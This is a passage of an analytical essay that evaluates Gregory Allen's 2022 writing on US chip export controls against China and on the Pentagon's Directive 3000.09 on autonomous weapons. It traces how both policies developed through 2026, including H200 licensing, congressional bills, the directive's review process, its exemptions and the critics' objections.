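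Allen had described the original threshold without questioning whether slower links would hinder Chinese developers much. By December 2023, he thought they had not. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had stocked up, and Tencent said it had enough A800s and H800s for several years.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, trained its models on H800s, chips that the 2022 rule had left legal. Its success is good evidence that the first version of the controls had a serious loophole, but weaker evidence of what a tight limit would have done.

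Chinese executives have described the shortage of chips as a constraint. Allen quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. A Tencent executive made a similar complaint in May 2025. Allen also cited Liang's remark that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, which Allen attributed to their using H800s instead of Nvidia's unrestricted H100s. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the slower links had done little harm to Chinese developers.

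### Did the controls backfire?

Some of the strongest criticism came from Allen's own institution. A paper by CSIS's Economics Program argued that the controls had helped set China's chip industry on a path toward removing American technology altogether (CSIS, 2024). On this view, the United States loses sales now and will lose influence later, while China gets a supply chain that American rules can't restrict. Nvidia's Huang made a related argument in December 2026, warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His argument may be right even though Nvidia profits from sales to China. Critics had raised much the same objection in September 2022.

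Allen had conceded much of this in The Wire China. Selling China nearly everything or nearly nothing would be a consistent policy, he said, but the United States had announced that it meant to hold China back and then let much of the equipment through. He called this "the worst of all possible worlds," since it gave China both a reason and the means to replace American technology. He thought the original October 7 controls had done this, though he blamed the first Trump administration more.

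In his 2025 testimony, Allen replied to the critics that wanting to replace American technology is different from being able to. He accepted that the controls had increased China's desire to do so, but pointed out that China had also come to dominate solar cells, where the United States applied no export controls, and had made rapid gains in electric cars. He cited a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, as evidence that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended more on how difficult the technology was than on how strictly the United States controlled it. YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology in 2019, when no significant controls applied to the company.

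The comparison across industries is persuasive, and it should make anyone cautious about blaming the controls for everything China has built since. The YMTC example is less helpful to Allen. He himself says the company acted because it feared future controls, after the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018. That supports the critics' view that American threats start such campaigns.

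Allen also asked the senators to imagine selling nuclear submarines to China. In his analogy, China would buy and copy them while still funding its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve an American lead. But navies don't choose submarines the way cloud companies choose chips. By Allen's own 2022 account, Chinese chip designers had fallen behind because Chinese customers preferred Nvidia, and the critics wanted to preserve that preference.

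The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by making computing power scarce, and they have probably made China more determined to do without American suppliers. Allen concluded in 2025 that the controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies at different times. That assessment is more accurate than his 2022 language of strangling, but it is much harder to turn into a forecast.

### US policy in December 2026

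The United States no longer refuses nearly all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, without a presumption of denial, if the seller meets extra security requirements. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are still excluded. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 by the formula BIS used in 2022, when the threshold was 4,800. Allen had expected the government to keep the threshold fixed, but it tightened the limit after a year and has now relaxed it well beyond the original level.

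By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to China's military. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

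Allen did not foresee the change. In December 2023 he said he didn't expect a Republican administration to relax the controls, because few Republican leaders wanted a looser policy. He had also treated weak enforcement mainly as a shortage of resources, but a larger budget would not have changed what the agency's leaders wanted it to do. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

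The government has meanwhile become stricter about chips outside China. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on data centers abroad. Companies will need licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, which is meant to stop Chinese customers from using them remotely, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

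Many in Congress disagree. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described three bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defense bill, which had not become law by early December:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
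- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

All three address problems related to those on Allen's 2022 list.

### Influence

Allen's report appeared on October 11, 2022, four days after the rule was published, so it could not have shaped the rule, but it did help other people understand it. BIS had published a long technical document, which Allen explained as four connected steps with a purpose. Other CSIS researchers adopted this reading in their own analysis of the controls and credited him. In 2023, The Wire China introduced him as "one of the most influential analysts in Washington" on the subject, though its interviewer had once worked at CSIS. His invitations to testify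 before the commission in 2023 and the Senate subcommittee in 2025 are firmer evidence that people in government wanted his views.

Allen's influence on policy is harder to show. The deal with Japan and the Netherlands matched his advice, but the federal AI commission had recommended something similar in 2021, and the administration had consulted allies before it issued the rule. Allen predicted in the report that an agreement would be a White House priority. Cambricon's listing came so soon after the report that officials were probably already working on it.

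The 2023 rule on foreign subsidiaries is the best candidate for a policy that Allen influenced. He had publicly described the gap a year before BIS closed it, but BIS could have noticed it without him, so the timing alone doesn't prove his influence. The budget increase was his most specific proposal and the one that most clearly originated with him and his colleagues, but in 2024 he was still asking Congress for the money.

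## What did Allen say about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems was Allen's other main subject that year, and it was closer to his old job at the JAIC. The Defense Department first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. It announced an update in 2022, and the new version took effect on January 25, 2023. In a June 2022 commentary, Allen mainly argued that the Pentagon had neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human to approve each attack, although many people, including senior officers, thought otherwise.

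### How the directive works

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets, and neither definition mentions AI. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still track possible targets, recommend an order of attack and steer itself to the target the operator chose.

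Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing and let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Autonomous weapons, unless exempt, also need a senior review, in which three top officials must give their approval at each of two stages:

- **Before formal development:** the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
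- **Before fielding**, meaning operational use: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The officials must verify seven points each time. Before development, for example, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Laboratory research and early experiments come before formal development, so they need no senior review.

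Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt:

1. Supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. "Supervised" means that the weapon can choose its own targets but an operator can step in and stop it.
2. Supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard.
3. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

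All three exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, not people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the requirements for testing and human judgment. Any one of the reviewing officials can ask for a waiver. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2012 wording suggested the officials had to ask together.

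The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. In its autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it detects with a library of enemy radars, and attacks a source that matches. Its operator chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar. Under the directive, a general type of target is not a "specific target group," so the Harpy does not count as semi-autonomous. It is also an attack weapon, so the exemptions for defense don't apply and the Pentagon would have to review it before fielding it.

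The answer for a counter-drone gun at a staffed base depends on how it works:

| How the gun works | Type | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator must select every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The gun selects drones during a mass attack, and an operator can stop it | Supervised autonomous | No |
| The gun selects drones, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| The gun selects enemy soldiers as well as drones | Autonomous | Yes |

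### The officers who misread it

Allen's best example of this confusion was a February 2021 statement by Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office. Pelini said that existing policy required a human to take part in the decision to fire. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong." No Pentagon policy contained such a requirement or the phrase "human in the loop." The directive allowed defenses against drones to fire without a human decision, and they didn't even need a senior review.

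The other example was General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. Murray said in April 2021 that he believed a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against people, and that this was "well within our current policies." This is weaker evidence of a misreading, because Murray may have meant only that his own position was consistent with the policy. The directive also treats weapons that target people more strictly, since none of its exemptions for autonomous weapons covers them.

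Allen generally approved of the directive and thought it needed an update but not a broad rewrite. It allowed for autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already used, such as missile defenses. It also allowed for new kinds that might become desirable, for instance if Russia deployed AI-enabled ones in Ukraine. New kinds had to pass a demanding review. By his account of the 2012 version, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met 11 requirements. He thought the best proof of the review's rigor was that no part of the department had tried to pass it.

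That proves little, because the old directive did not explain how to start a review or whom to ask, as Scharre told Breaking Defense for *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Allen's examples suggest that officers may also have proposed no autonomous weapons because they thought such weapons were forbidden.

Allen also left out the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment," which was already in the 2012 version. He was right that this does not mean a human must approve each attack. But it is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human role, and it probably explains some of the confusion he was trying to clear up.

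### Allen's four requests and the 2023 text

Allen wanted the Pentagon to define "AI-enabled," a term it had begun using in policy without saying what it meant. He asked whether the whole F-35 fighter program would count as building AI-enabled weapons if its developers used machine learning to improve one of the aircraft's many sensors. The 2023 directive still does not define the term, but it does explain how using AI affects the requirements for a weapon. Whether the weapon needs a senior review depends on who selects the targets, regardless of whether it uses AI. Developers of weapons that use AI must also follow the department's AI ethics principles and responsible AI strategy, and test that the AI is robust. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, said that including these policies was part of its purpose (Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy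 accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023)).

His second request concerned retraining. Developers update a machine learning model by training it on new data, and may need to do this often as battlefield conditions change. Allen warned that if every update required another senior review, a formidable barrier could become "an insurmountable one." He proposed that the officials approve the process for producing new training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would require another review. He compared this to how the car industry handles software updates.

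The 2023 text partly addresses this. An approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, and the department must monitor it after fielding. But the directive does not mention retraining by name, so reviewers still have to decide when a model trained on new data has become substantially different.

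The third request was to clarify which features make a weapon autonomous. Allen stressed that only autonomy in selecting and engaging targets counts. A Pentagon official had spoken of using AI to "optimize flight characteristics" in hypersonic missiles, a use the directive does not cover. Allen worried that other countries might misunderstand such remarks, especially remarks about missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

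The Pentagon barely changed its definition of an autonomous weapon, but it defined "specific target group" for the first time. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification in the directive because it limits how much a weapon can do and still count as semi-autonomous. Allen had quoted the phrase in his commentary without asking for a definition.

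Finally, Allen asked the Pentagon to clarify which weapons need review. He included a simplified diagram and suggested that the department publish a similar one in a handbook. The 2023 directive has a full-page flowchart that leads an official through four questions about earlier approvals and exemptions. The directive also makes clear that adding autonomy to an existing weapon can trigger a review, and it now requires programs that claim an exemption to document why. A new working group advises programs on whether they need a review and helps them prepare, but the senior officials still make the decision.

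The flowchart is the closest match to anything Allen requested, but there is little reason to credit him with it. The Pentagon had announced the update before Allen wrote, and in May 2022 Horowitz had already said that some clarifications might be helpful. Horowitz attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every 10 years. At a CSIS event in 2024, he complimented Allen, his host, on having written "persuasively" about the directive, but did not say that Allen had influenced the text.

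The revision also expanded the exemptions, a change Allen had not requested. Under the 2012 version, people had to be in the same place as an exempt defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. They can now supervise it over a network. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon could keep firing after its connection failed. This could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon malfunctioned, as Patriot missile launchers did in 2003.

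The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and unlike the one for staffed bases, it is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he said. Tanks usually have people inside, so allowing attacks only on equipment does little to protect those people.

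Other changes made the policy stricter. Weapons must now stay within a set area as well as a set time, and the reviewers must consider risks to non-targets. But tests and training now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, whereas previously they had to "ensure" that it did. Scharre called this a softer requirement.

### What Allen said after the update

Allen seems not to have published a CSIS paper on the policy's final text. His most direct comment at the time was to a reporter, in Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023). He said the update showed that the department believed it could use autonomous weapons responsibly and ethically, including AI-enabled ones that use lethal force. He said the department wanted "a high bar both procedurally and technically," but "not a ban." He also thought the Pentagon had published the document partly to be a transparent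 world leader. He was describing the department's view, but he almost certainly shared it, judging by his 2022 commentary.

He returned to the subject in January 2024, when he interviewed Horowitz for CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Horowitz called the revision "mostly a good governance move." He said some people outside the Pentagon had thought it might be "building killer robots in the basement," while some inside thought it had prohibited autonomous weapons.

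Allen joked that "senior review" undersold a process that was "astonishingly senior." He said the policy did not inherently ban autonomous weapons but subjected them to extra scrutiny, both technical and from the department's top leaders. Horowitz agreed "more or less," adding that the department's commitment to the law of war was the same for every weapon. Allen cited jamming as a military reason for wanting autonomous weapons, as he had in his commentary on Russian drones.

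The interview was friendly, and Allen did not ask about the waiver, the wider exemptions or whether any weapon had ever gone through the review.

### The critics and the replies

Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control" and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive prohibits neither. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and made it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons.

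Horowitz and Allen agreed that there was no ban, so the disagreement was about whether there should be one. Horowitz argued that the reviews would keep the weapons safe, and that the Pentagon wanted them to work as much as anyone did. That is a reasonable response to the fear of malfunctions, but it doesn't address the moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, which applies even if the machine works perfectly.

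Human Rights Watch also complained that the directive doesn't explain what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The revision removed a reference to "loss of control" of a weapon. An unnamed Pentagon official told activists that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment."

Allen's own reading apparently supports the critics on this point. A February 2023 article in The Conversation reported that he argued the Pentagon's phrase set a lower standard than "meaningful human control," and that in some cases, such as surveillance aircraft, the appropriate level "may be little to none." The quotation's original source is unclear. It is not in his 2022 commentary or his statement to Defense One, and the example is odd because the directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. The argument is sound, though. The US mission to the United Nations said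 in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

One of Human Rights Watch's objections seems mistaken. The group feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would exclude unintended harm to civilians when a weapon hit its intended target. But the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, in a later clause that Human Rights Watch did not quote.

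Its complaint about secrecy is much better. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. When activists asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. So outsiders can't tell how often the department uses the review or the waiver. This is a problem for Allen's position too, because he relied on the review as the main safeguard.

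### The directive in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum aims to speed up AI adoption and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy." It does not specify whether the senior review should change.

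By then, the directive's definitions had become part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which clashed in February over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The directive allows such weapons with senior approval, so it could not settle that argument. Trump's memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

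In July, Just Security published an article calling for clearer definitions in the directive. Its example was a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which breaks up before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they then hunted for the individual tanks. It is also unclear how the definitions apply to AI that plans an operation or proposes courses of action to commanders but is not part of any one weapon.

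Congress may settle some of this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. These rules would partly answer the complaint about "appropriate" human judgment. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill had not become law by early December.

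Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).
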